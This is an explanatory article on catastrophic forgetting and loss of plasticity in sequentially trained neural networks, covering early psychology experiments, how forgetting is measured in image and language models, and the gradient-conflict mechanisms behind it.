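# Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity in sequentially trained neural networks

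## What are catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity?

Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity are two failures of artificial neural networks trained on one task after another. In catastrophic forgetting, training on later tasks makes the network much worse at earlier ones. In loss of plasticity, earlier training makes the network worse or slower at learning anything new. Psychologists who used small networks as models of human memory described the first failure around 1989 and the second around 2000. Both matter whenever a network has to keep learning after its initial training, as when a developer adapts a language model for one purpose and later for another.

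### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, which passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Their activity on one input is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is a property of the input, such as the furriness of an animal in a picture, that the network represents as a direction in that space. The last layer, called the readout, turns the features into an output such as "cat" or "dog".

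Training starts from small random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples, and gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it moves every weight a little in whichever direction reduces the loss:

w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the step size, or learning rate. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the slopes. The loss covers only the current training examples, and no other term measures whether the network keeps its earlier abilities. The update therefore changes a weight to reduce the current loss even if an earlier ability depends on that weight.

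Sequential training repeats this procedure on one task after another, each time starting from the weights left by the previous task. Let L₁ be the loss on task 1, w₁ the weights after task 1, and w₂ the weights after task 2. Catastrophic forgetting means that L₁(w₂) is much higher than L₁(w₁). Loss of plasticity means that a network trained on a new task from the weights left by earlier tasks ends up clearly worse at that task than if it had started from fresh random weights and trained for the same number of steps.

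Since the two comparisons are separate, a learner can pass or fail each one independently.

| Learner | Earlier tasks | New tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps and learns | Performance holds | Learns them well | A new network trained on all old and new data together |
| Only keeps | Performance holds | Learns them badly or not at all | A network with frozen weights |
| Only learns | Performance collapses | Learns them well | A small network after two tasks in sequence |
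| Does neither | Performance collapses | Learns them badly | A network late in a very long sequence of tasks |

Both problems can occur together, as in the last row. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used ordinary training on a sequence of 2,000 image tasks, and accuracy on each new task fell from 89% to 77%. Ordinary training also does nothing to protect the old tasks. They consider plasticity more fundamental than remembering old tasks, because a system without plasticity can become useless as soon as its data change.

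### The stability–plasticity dilemma

The second and third rows of the table look like opposite ends of a single scale, which is roughly how the theorist Stephen Grossberg posed the problem. A learning system has to be plastic enough to learn about significant new events, but stable enough that irrelevant or endlessly repeated events do not erase what it knows. Grossberg also asked which inputs are worth learning from at all, a question that later work on neural networks mostly leaves out. In a typical modern experiment, every task in the sequence counts as worth learning.

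Grossberg's own answer, from 1976, was adaptive resonance theory (ART). Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, presents it as a theory of how the brain learns quickly in a changing world without erasing earlier memories. In the basic model, an input activates the stored category that fits it best, and that category sends back a template of the expected input. If the template and input match closely enough, the model learns by shifting the template slightly towards the input. Otherwise, it rules out that category and tries the next one. When no category fits, an unused unit takes the input as the start of a new category, so unfamiliar material doesn't alter the old templates. Setting the threshold for a match involves a trade-off, because a strict threshold produces many narrow categories and a loose one produces a few coarse ones. In the simpler versions, the final categories also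 depend heavily on the order of the examples.

Most networks in use today have no such gate. Every input passes through one shared set of weights, and every training example can change all of them. The psychologist Martial Mermillod and co-workers have observed that, for networks of this kind, researchers long studied the two halves of the dilemma, excessive plasticity and excessive stability, in separate literatures. The early experiments in each literature show one of these failures without the other.

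### Forgetting without loss of plasticity

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the best-known demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in 1989, using a network they trained to do sums. The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, according to *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* (Murre, 1992). Each digit was represented by three neighbouring active units out of twelve, so the codes for 3 and 4 shared two active units.

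The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right. Then it trained on the "twos" facts alone. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, gives the course of the collapse: within one to five trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%, five trials later they stood at 1%, and by the fifteenth trial there were none. Murre's account has the earliest steps, 57% after one run through the twos and 30% after two. (The two accounts disagree on whether the second set included 1+2 and 2+1, which belong to both tables, but a drop of this size does not hang on two facts out of 17.)

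When McCloskey and Cohen trained the same kind of network on all the facts mixed together, it learned them without trouble. So the network had enough capacity for both sets, and the sums do not contradict each other; the order of training caused the forgetting. The network trained in sequence also learned the twos easily, so its plasticity was intact.

In a second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen compared their network with people. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had asked volunteers to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained their network on the same kind of lists, with an extra input pattern to mark which list each pair belonged to. After the amount of second-list training that left people remembering about half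 of the first list, the network got almost none of it right, and its wrong answers tended to resemble the second list. The researchers tried different numbers of hidden units, other learning rates, extra training on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes helped enough. The mismatch was serious for psychologists because a model of human memory should forget as people do.

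A year later, Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in recognition tests, where a person studies a list of items and later tells them apart from new ones. Ratcliff used encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input as output, and treated a close copy as a sign that the item was familiar. When the networks were trained on items in sequence, they rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones, even with a larger hidden layer. With more learning, their ability to separate studied from unstudied items also fell, or rose and then fell, whereas in people it improves. This second problem is not forgetting in the usual sense. It can happen when a network gets so good at copying in general that it also copies items it was never trained on.

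Murre later measured how well a small network remembers patterns after strictly sequential training. The network learned to copy ten random patterns one at a time, each until the correlation between output and target exceeded 0.99, and never saw earlier patterns again. Averaged over 100 repetitions, its final recall across all ten patterns was worse than the 0.863 that an untrained network scores by chance on such patterns. Increasing the number of hidden units from five to twenty made little difference.

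### Loss of plasticity without forgetting

Research on loss of plasticity began with the observation that adults recognise and name words they learned early in life faster than words they learned late. Some researchers doubted that a neural network could show this effect, because catastrophic forgetting should favour the most recently learned items. But that argument assumes that training on the early items stops, whereas people keep hearing early words like "dog" after they learn later ones like "mortgage".

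Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, therefore kept the early items in training when they added the late ones. This largely removes forgetting as a factor and leaves only how well the network learns the late items. Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, describe the network as having 100 input units, 50 hidden units and 100 output units. Each input was a random pattern with a fifth of the units switched on, and the correct output was the same pattern with 10% of its bits changed at random.

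The network learned late items less well than early ones, and Mermillod, Bonin and colleagues (2012) list the main findings in *Computational Evidence That Frequency Trajectory Theory Does Not Oppose But Emerges From …*. Even when the late set was trained more often after its introduction, so that both sets had the same total exposure by the end, the network did better on the early set. Once the network had learned an early item, the experimenters could train it a tenth as often without harm, though removing it altogether led to some forgetting. Items introduced very late needed very frequent training to be learned properly at all. Ellis and Lambon Ralph found that the network's hidden units distinguished late items less well than early ones, which they attributed to a gradual reduction in the network's plasticity. The large weight changes of early training had left the network less responsive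 to its errors on late items.

In *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, Smith, Cottrell and Anderson trained a network on 200 random patterns, all present from the start. The patterns it learned earlier ended with lower error, with a correlation of 0.749 between time of learning and final error. This is limited evidence that early learning itself lowers error, because some patterns may be easier, and so both quick to learn and accurate in the end. Consistent with that explanation, the earliest patterns tended to be the ones most like the rest of the set.

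Zevin and Seidenberg showed that the disadvantage of items learned late depends on how much they share with items learned early. They trained a reading model, which maps spelling to sound, on 68 short words split into two lists. The lists had no letter or sound in common in the same position; one had words like COB and HOG, the other words like BAD and PANE. They presented one list often at first and rarely later, and did the reverse with the other, keeping total exposure almost identical. The model needed 270 exposures on average to learn a late word and 242 to learn an early one. By the end it pronounced every word correctly, but the remaining error was 1.13 on the late list and 0.74 on the early one. When they redistributed the same words so that the two lists shared letters and sounds, a late word took only 52 exposures, against 262 for an early one, and the difference in final error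 disappeared.

So earlier training can help or hurt later learning, depending on how much of it carries over to the new material. Useful carry-over can hide loss of plasticity, making it harder to detect. The networks in these studies were also shallow and used neither the activation functions nor the training algorithms that are now standard. Dohare and colleagues call the early work "tantalizing hints", which seems fair.

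### Three settings for a sequence of tasks

How much a network appears to forget depends a lot on what information it is given during testing. Suppose a network learns to recognize handwritten digits in five tasks, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

In the *task-incremental* setting, each test image comes with the identity of its task. The network only has to classify an image as a 2 or a 3, for example, and it can have a separate readout for each pair of digits. If it does, later training doesn't change the old readouts and can cause forgetting only by changing the hidden features that the readouts share.

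In the *domain-incremental* setting, the network isn't given the task identity, but it doesn't need it because the outputs mean the same thing in every task. An example is classifying digits as odd or even. All five tasks share one readout, so later training can overwrite the readout too. McCloskey and Cohen's addition tasks are closest to this setting.

In the *class-incremental* setting, the network must choose among all ten digits without being told which task an example comes from. This is much harder because it must tell a 2 from an 8 without having trained on the two together, and by the end of the last task every recent example has been labeled 8 or 9. A network that outputs only 8s and 9s can score at most 20% on a test with equal numbers of each digit. However, its features may still separate 2s from 3s well, and the same weights could score far higher if the task identity were supplied.

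A measure of forgetting therefore means little without its setting, and neither does the success of a remedy such as elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Experimenters can also reveal task information through routine choices. In their image experiment, Dohare and colleagues followed common practice by resetting the output weights at every task switch, and they acknowledge that this gives the learning system privileged information about when tasks change.

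### Training from scratch

A crude way to avoid both failures is to keep collecting data and periodically train a new network on all of it. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common strategy where data change over time. The new network starts with fresh weights, so no earlier training can have reduced its plasticity. The loss includes the old examples alongside the new ones, so gradient descent has to reduce the error on both, as it did when McCloskey and Cohen mixed their addition problems.

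The computation needed to retrain from scratch grows quickly with the number of tasks. If all tasks are the same size and a new network trains on all the data so far each time one arrives, the total work after n tasks is 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 units, compared with n units for sequential training. For ten tasks that is 55 units compared with 10, and for a hundred it is 5,050 compared with 100. Retraining also requires storing all the old data and still having the right to use it. Retraining less often takes less computation but leaves the network out of date in between, which is a problem for a robot in a house whose layout keeps changing, an example from Dohare and colleagues. Retraining a large language model from scratch means processing trillions of words again to add what may be a few thousand examples. Developers fine-tune the existing model instead, and risk both catastrophic forgetting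 and loss of plasticity.

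## How is forgetting measured?

Researchers usually measure forgetting by testing a network on all the tasks each time it finishes one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, put the results in a matrix R, where R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. A row shows the network at one moment, and a column follows one task over time. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

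| Network after training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.95 | | |
| Task 2 | 0.97 | 0.93 | |
| Task 3 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

### Scores from the accuracy matrix

*Average accuracy* is the mean of the last row, (0.60 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.783. It is a poor measure of forgetting on its own, because a network that learned all three tasks to about 0.78 accuracy and forgot nothing would get the same score.

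*Backward transfer* is the average change on the earlier tasks since the network finished training on each of them. With T tasks, it is the mean of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over every task before the last:

((0.60 − 0.95) + (0.85 − 0.93)) / 2 = −0.215

A negative value means forgetting. A positive value means that later training improved the earlier tasks.

*Forward transfer* uses cells left blank in the table. It is the accuracy on a task just before training on it, minus the accuracy of an untrained network, averaged over every task after the first. If an untrained network scores 0.50 on each task, and the trained one scores 0.60 on task 2 and 0.54 on task 3 just before training on each, forward transfer is 0.07. It doesn't measure plasticity, because a network with no initial advantage on a task can still learn it quickly.

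Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed two more scores. Their *forgetting measure* compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the best accuracy the network had reached on it before the last task. In the example, task 1 peaked at 0.97 after training on task 2, so the result is:

((0.97 − 0.60) + (0.93 − 0.85)) / 2 = 0.225

The forgetting score is 0.01 larger than the loss in backward transfer because training on task 2 first raised accuracy on task 1 by 0.02, and the network later lost that gain too, which adds 0.01 when averaged over the two earlier tasks. The forgetting score can never be smaller than the loss in backward transfer, and the two match only if accuracy on every earlier task peaked right after training on that task. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), for example, ordinary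 training of a language model gave a backward transfer of −18.5% and a forgetting score of 18.5%. Some papers also use "forgetting" to mean backward transfer with the sign reversed, so it helps to check the formula before comparing numbers.

*Intransigence*, the other score, is the accuracy on the newest task of a reference network trained on all the data so far, minus that of the sequentially trained network. If joint training reaches 0.96 on task 3 and sequential training reaches 0.90, intransigence is 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06. Intransigence can have causes other than loss of plasticity. In the class-incremental setting, a network may do badly on new classes because it has no old examples to contrast them with. Chaudhry and colleagues found that storing a few old examples reduced intransigence considerably.

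A network can also show low forgetting because it learned little in the first place. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on 20 tasks of rotated handwritten digits. With one pass through each task's data, backward transfer was −0.08 and average accuracy at the end was 0.53. With five passes, they were −0.40 and 0.43. These figures imply that accuracy right after training on each task averaged about 0.61 with one pass and about 0.81 with five. The extra training lowered final accuracy, but much of the fivefold difference in forgetting arose because the network had learned more to begin with.

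### Testing the features with linear probes

All of these scores depend on the readout as well as the features. Suppose each task has its own readout, and later training only shuffles the order of the hidden units that feed them. Accuracy on the old tasks would collapse, although the features would still carry the same information. Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, use this example to argue for linear probes. They freeze the network, train a new linear readout on the old task's training data, and test it on held-out examples. They measure forgetting in the features by how much the probe's accuracy falls between two points in training.

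Researchers split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, into two tasks. Training on the second task cut accuracy on the first from about 85% to 63.6%, but the accuracy of a probe on the last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. In another experiment, with ten tasks of ten categories each, accuracy on the first task dropped from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a probe at the end still reached 64.8%. Making the network four times as wide barely changed final accuracy on the first task (21.2%) but raised probe accuracy to 70.5%, so whether width appears to help depends on the measure.

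High probe accuracy does not prove that the network has retained information from the old task. In an online version of the ten-task experiment, the network scored 18.6% on the first task just after learning it and 12.2% at the end, but a probe at the end reached 39.8%. The probe may have used the early features better than the original readout did, or later tasks may have built features that happen to suit the first one.

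Some information does seem to be lost. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a linear map meant to undo the change in the features restored most of the probe accuracy, but restored all of it for only one of the training methods. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish two kinds of damage that could explain such a result. In the first, the readout no longer lines up with an intact feature, and realigning the readout can repair this. In the second, a feature has faded or come to overlap with others, and later layers cannot undo this.

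### Measuring how fast a network relearns

The first formal measure of forgetting in psychology was the effort of relearning. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the method, and Hetherington and Seidenberg applied it to catastrophic forgetting in 1989, according to *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021). If a network relearns an old task faster than it would learn it from scratch, some trace of the earlier learning must remain.

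In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied a variant of this test to a language model. They trained the model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps. To find out whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies saved during the first 150 steps scored close to 100% on that other half, and copies saved at the end of training scored 96%.

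The retraining questions contained no answers to the test questions, so the facts must still have been in the weights. The model had lost the ability to use them when asked, which Zheng and colleagues call a loss of task alignment. This still registers as forgetting in the accuracy matrix, and the user still gets a wrong answer, but it is much easier to repair than the loss of the facts themselves.

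Relearning speed is an imperfect measure of forgetting because it depends on plasticity as well as memory. A network that has become slow to learn anything will also relearn old tasks slowly, however much it has retained. A fair test therefore needs a control that went through the same later training. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built such a control using invented facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. One copy of the model learned a fact, such as which answer goes with a given name. The control copy saw the same names and answers but never the link between them. Both then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 other facts.

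When Zhou retrained both copies, the one that had previously learned the fact picked it up faster. By a rough conversion, it needed about 18% fewer training updates. Forgetting was only partial at that point, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for what the model could still recall. The advantage is far smaller than the near-complete recovery in the biography experiment, but the two results are consistent. Zhou measured how much training it took to teach each fact again, whereas Zheng and colleagues restored a general way of answering that gave access to thousands of facts at once.

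### The stability gap

The matrix has one row per task, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes during training on a task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply as a new task begins, then partly recovers before the task ends. They call this the *stability gap*. It appeared even with methods designed to prevent forgetting, including replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data.

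De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on 100 image categories, split into 20 tasks. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. They also recorded the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the network had learned it. When they tested after every update, these minimums averaged 0.5%, so accuracy on a typical earlier task had fallen almost to zero at some point. When they tested only every 1,000 updates, the average was 3.6%, because they missed the lowest points of many drops.

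The gap grew when successive tasks were less alike. In a sequence of three tasks with rotated digits, the researchers increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees. Average final accuracy fell by only 6.6 percentage points, but average minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

In their explanation for replay, the network already fits the stored old examples well when the task switches, so the gradient of the loss on them is close to zero, while the gradient on the new task is large. The first updates therefore follow the new task's gradient almost entirely and raise the loss on the old examples. As that loss rises, its gradient grows, and the network relearns the old examples. On this account, replay preserves old knowledge partly by restoring it after the network has begun to forget it.

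A temporary drop in performance hardly matters if people use the network only after training, but it matters a great deal for a robot that has to act while it learns. In either case, it can mislead researchers, because the amount of forgetting they report depends on when they test. Zhou's first, widely spaced tests showed the most forgetting at step 250, but more frequent tests showed much more around step 100.

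Recovery can happen even when the model never sees the old data again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on invented biographies and then only on new ones. With one choice of new biographies, recall of a group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined again. Researchers could not have determined from a single test at the lowest point whether the facts were erased or still stored in the model.

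### Scoring language models

A language model's initial training isn't a list of tasks with a test set for each, so there is no obvious set of columns for the matrix. Researchers generally use benchmarks instead. They test the model on subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tune it on something else, and run the same tests again. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example that used tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. *InstructReplay* (2026) uses a typical current score, which is the average fall over five benchmarks, counting a gain on any benchmark as zero. This stops gains from cancelling losses, but random variation pushes the score above zero even if fine-tuning has changed nothing.

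An average score can hide a large loss on one benchmark. In 20 of the 68 training runs in *CFA* (2026), the average across benchmarks fell by less than 5%, if at all, but the score on the worst benchmark fell by more than 20%. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, therefore report separate scores for many abilities, based on 28 benchmarks, and label a relative fall of more than 20% catastrophic. After fine-tuning on legal data, one of their models, with 80 billion parameters (weights), had barely changed on standard tests of knowledge (+0.4%) and instruction-following (+0.7%), but its performance across languages had dropped by 16.4%. They also count harmful changes in how a model usually responds, such as the length of its answers. This is useful for someone deploying a model, but it stretches the term "forgetting" well beyond lost performance on earlier tasks.

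Even accuracy on a single benchmark can hide losses. If a model forgets the answers to ten questions out of a hundred and gets ten others right for the first time, its accuracy doesn't change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right.

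On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are just luck. Two models that guess at random between two options will produce a right-to-wrong change on a quarter of the questions. For k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of such changes due to chance as:

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, the correction is 0.2 / 3 × 0.3 = 0.02. If 10% of the answers went from right to wrong, about 8% would remain after the correction. The paper's figure for this example is about 6%, which doesn't match its formula. The correction assumes that guesses before and after fine-tuning are independent, which seems doubtful. A lightly fine-tuned model may well repeat many of its old guesses, and then the formula subtracts too much.

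### When a new answer format looks like lost knowledge

A scoring program normally requires an answer in a particular form, such as a single letter, and fine-tuning can change the form a model uses. Harmon and colleagues found that some models fine-tuned on code gave a number when the options were numbers and the test required a letter. Others put the answer inside Python code. The program may mark such answers wrong even if their content is correct, so the measured amount of forgetting depends on how the program extracts answers.

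One check is to count how often a model's answers aren't in the requested format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and asked for each answer on a specific final line. After fine-tuning, a quarter of the answers didn't follow this format. Their scoring program searched the rest of the text for those answers, and they reported how often it had to do so alongside accuracy. Another check is to put a new fact in the prompt and see whether the model can still use it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), accuracy on such questions fell from 83.3% to 73.9% after twenty rounds of training on other facts. Some wrong answers about old facts may therefore come from a weaker ability to use any fact.

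The opposite error is also possible, in which a better-looking style hides a real loss. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned repeatedly on short passages of textbook prose. The score for character overlap between its free-text answers and the reference answers rose from 0.292 to 0.506, while its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 70.9% to 67.9%.

Confirming differences of this size also takes more than one training run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the data. Their three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a spread larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

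## Why does training on new data overwrite old knowledge?

A training step on a new task changes weights that old tasks also use. Whether the step harms an old task depends on the angle between the two tasks' gradients.

### One training step

Suppose a network has learned task A and takes one gradient step on task B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the current weights w. The step changes the weights by −η g_B. For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights, so

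L_A(w − η g_B) − L_A(w) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on B also lowers the loss on A. If it is negative, the step raises the loss on A, which is interference. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and the loss on A changes only by terms of order η², as *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes.

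A single linear unit shows when the inner product is negative. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient on an example is the error (output minus target) times the input. For one example from each task,

g_A · g_B = error_A × error_B × (x_A · x_B)

So the gradients conflict when the inputs overlap and the output is too low on one example and too high on the other. The same rule holds for the readout of a deep network, with features in place of inputs.

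### An example with two weights

Take a unit with weights (1, 0), whose output is w · x. On the input (1, 0) it gives the correct answer, 1. Now train it on the input (0.6, 0.8) with target 0. Its output there is 0.6, so the error is 0.6, and one step with η = 1 gives

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The new answer is now 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0, as it should be, but the old answer has fallen from 1 to 0.64. Other new examples do no damage:

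| New input and target | Weights after one step | Old answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), target 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 |
| (0, 1), target 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8), target 0.6 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The input (0, 1) is orthogonal to the old one, so the unit learns it with a weight that doesn't affect the old answer. If the new input is (0.6, 0.8) with target 0.6, the old weights already fit both examples, so nothing changes. Training on this second example can even help if the unit has only half learned the old task. Starting from weights (0.5, 0), one step gives (0.68, 0.24), which raises the old answer from 0.5 to 0.68.

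The forgetting in the conflicting case was avoidable, since the weights (1, −0.75) give the right answer on both examples. But gradient descent moved straight to the nearest weights that fit the new example.

The loss formula predicts no change in the old loss at the start, because the old answer is exactly right and g_A is therefore zero. But the old output changes immediately, by −η × error_B × (x_A · x_B) = −0.36. If the unit had taken many small steps instead of one large one, the first step would have pushed the old answer slightly below its target. From then on, the two errors would have had opposite signs, and the inner product of the gradients would have been negative.

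### Gradient conflict in larger networks

Forgetting also increases with gradient conflict in more complicated systems. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varied a second task from an exact copy of the first to its reverse, with opposite targets on the same inputs. As the two tasks' gradients went from aligned to opposed, forgetting rose from zero to its maximum. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained language models on questions they had got wrong, then retested them on questions they had got right. Among the old questions whose gradients conflicted with the new data, forgetting was concentrated in the one-third with the strongest conflict.

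Larger models overwrite less old knowledge because unrelated gradients overlap less in them. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient from a small added task, within the neurons that performed the task. The similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and was practically zero in one with a billion.

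However, *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a new task's gradient falls disproportionately on the directions that the old weight matrices amplify most, even before the first update on that task. In the layers inspected, the parts of the matrices involving those directions received 2.2 to 8.9 times the average gradient energy per entry. If earlier tasks rely on the same directions, new training disrupts those tasks more than updates in random directions would.

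### Which layers change most

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) looked for the layers responsible for forgetting. They trained three kinds of image network on five categories of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a separate readout for each task. During the second task, activations barely changed in the lower layers, near the input, but changed a great deal in the higher layers, near the output. Freezing the lowest layers hardly affected learning of the second task. After training, resetting the highest layers to their earlier values restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the same number of low layers.

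Lower layers still held most of the information needed for the first task. In one network, accuracy on that task fell from 77.1% to 59.2%, but a linear probe on the activations of all layers reached 75.9%. This probe relied less on the final layers than one trained before the forgetting.

This is not a rule for all networks. Different studies of language models have located forgetting in early attention layers, lower layers and feed-forward layers. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) trained multilingual models further, then moved the weights of one group of layers at a time back towards their original values. Moving the last group back made little difference to reading comprehension, but the effects on translation varied with the language family and the direction of translation.

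### Why partly similar tasks interfere most

Ramasesh and colleagues also found, puzzlingly, that similarity between tasks reduced forgetting in one experiment and increased it in another. When a network first learned to tell two animals apart, training on a second pair of animals caused less forgetting than training on a pair of objects, such as a ship and a truck. But when it first learned two animals and two objects together, training on a new pair of animals caused more forgetting of the old animals than of the old objects.

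Their explanation freezes the features after the first task and lets only the readout change. The change in the output on an old image x is then

Δf(x) = −η × sum over new images x′ of (overlap of the features of x and x′) × (slope of the loss at x′)

This works like the two-weight example, but with many new examples at once. If the network represents the two tasks very differently, their features hardly overlap and the old outputs barely change. If the tasks are nearly identical, the features overlap, but the old readout already gives nearly the right answers, so training changes little. Forgetting peaks in between, where new images activate the old features but require different outputs.

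Training a network only on animals doesn't teach it to represent objects with distinct features, so even an image of a ship activates much of what it learned about animals. A network trained on both has learned to separate them.

The researchers varied task similarity gradually by training networks on blends of first-task and second-task images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. Forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends.

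They also tested the role of overlap more directly. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from planes, then froze its features. Next, they multiplied the features of cat and horse images by a rotation matrix and trained the readout to distinguish cats from horses. The larger the rotation, the less these features overlapped with those of cars and planes, and the less the network forgot. At 90 degrees, the first task's predictions stayed almost unchanged even though the readout weights changed a lot, so large weight changes need not cause forgetting. This is not a remedy for forgetting, because the researchers chose the rotation by hand and applied it only to second-task images. The next section covers how fine-tuning itself affects the angles between features.

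Later evidence on the peak is mixed. Masip and colleagues also found more damage between tasks with shared but misaligned features than between tasks with separate ones. But *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) found that forgetting only increased as two tasks shared fewer classes. Tasks with different classes can still share many features, so the tasks in that experiment may not have been different enough for forgetting to start falling.

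### Collision and erosion in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its readout scores every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one token's probability must lower others. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this constraint to decompose the gradient inner product.

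They start from the *force* that a training example exerts on each token's score: 1 for the correct token and 0 for any other, minus the model's current probability for it. If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.9 and the training text continues with "To", the force on "B" is −0.9. Write f for the list of forces, h for the final features and W for the readout matrix. The effect of one training token on the log-probability of an old answer is then approximately

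η (f_old · f_new)(h_old · h_new) + η (Wᵀf_old · Wᵀf_new) × S

where S adds up the similarity of the two contexts' activations across the layers. A negative total means that the model becomes less confident in the old answer.

The first term is the direct channel, which is strong when the old and new examples push on the same tokens. The second term, the readout-mediated channel, carries the forces back through the readout into the rest of the network, where tokens with similar readout weights can affect each other even if the examples share no tokens. (The strength of this backward signal also affects how well the model learns later tasks.) In the models tested, activations nearly always overlap positively, so whether an update helps or harms old knowledge depends mainly on the forces.

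The formula is only a rough guide to individual updates. At the start of fine-tuning, it estimated the size of the readout-mediated effects fairly well, but when all 24 layers of one model were included, it predicted the sign no better than chance. After 100 updates, it got the sign right about 70% of the time.

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways that negative effects add up. In a *collision*, one or a few updates conflict strongly with what the model predicts. They detect collisions by the squared length of the force, which they call its energy. Energy approaches 2 when the model puts nearly all its probability on a single wrong token, but is about 1 when the model spreads its probability thinly over many tokens. High energy therefore indicates that the model confidently predicted a different token, not just that it gave the correct one a low probability. Such updates are rare in on-policy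 training, which may be one reason it causes less forgetting.

In *erosion*, many weak conflicts push in the same direction. For example, a model that answers multiple-choice questions with a letter might then be trained on worked solutions to maths problems. Each solution makes openings like "To solve this" slightly more likely. No single update does much harm, but after thousands of them the model may start a worked solution when asked for a letter.

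If these are different processes, different controls should work on them. Ren and colleagues tested one control by skipping tokens whose energy exceeded a threshold while fine-tuning models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Thresholds of 1.8 and 1.5 changed maths accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points, while a threshold of 1.0 removed much of the useful learning. Limiting energy helped general abilities more at higher learning rates, but it barely changed the total probability of the letters A to D on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

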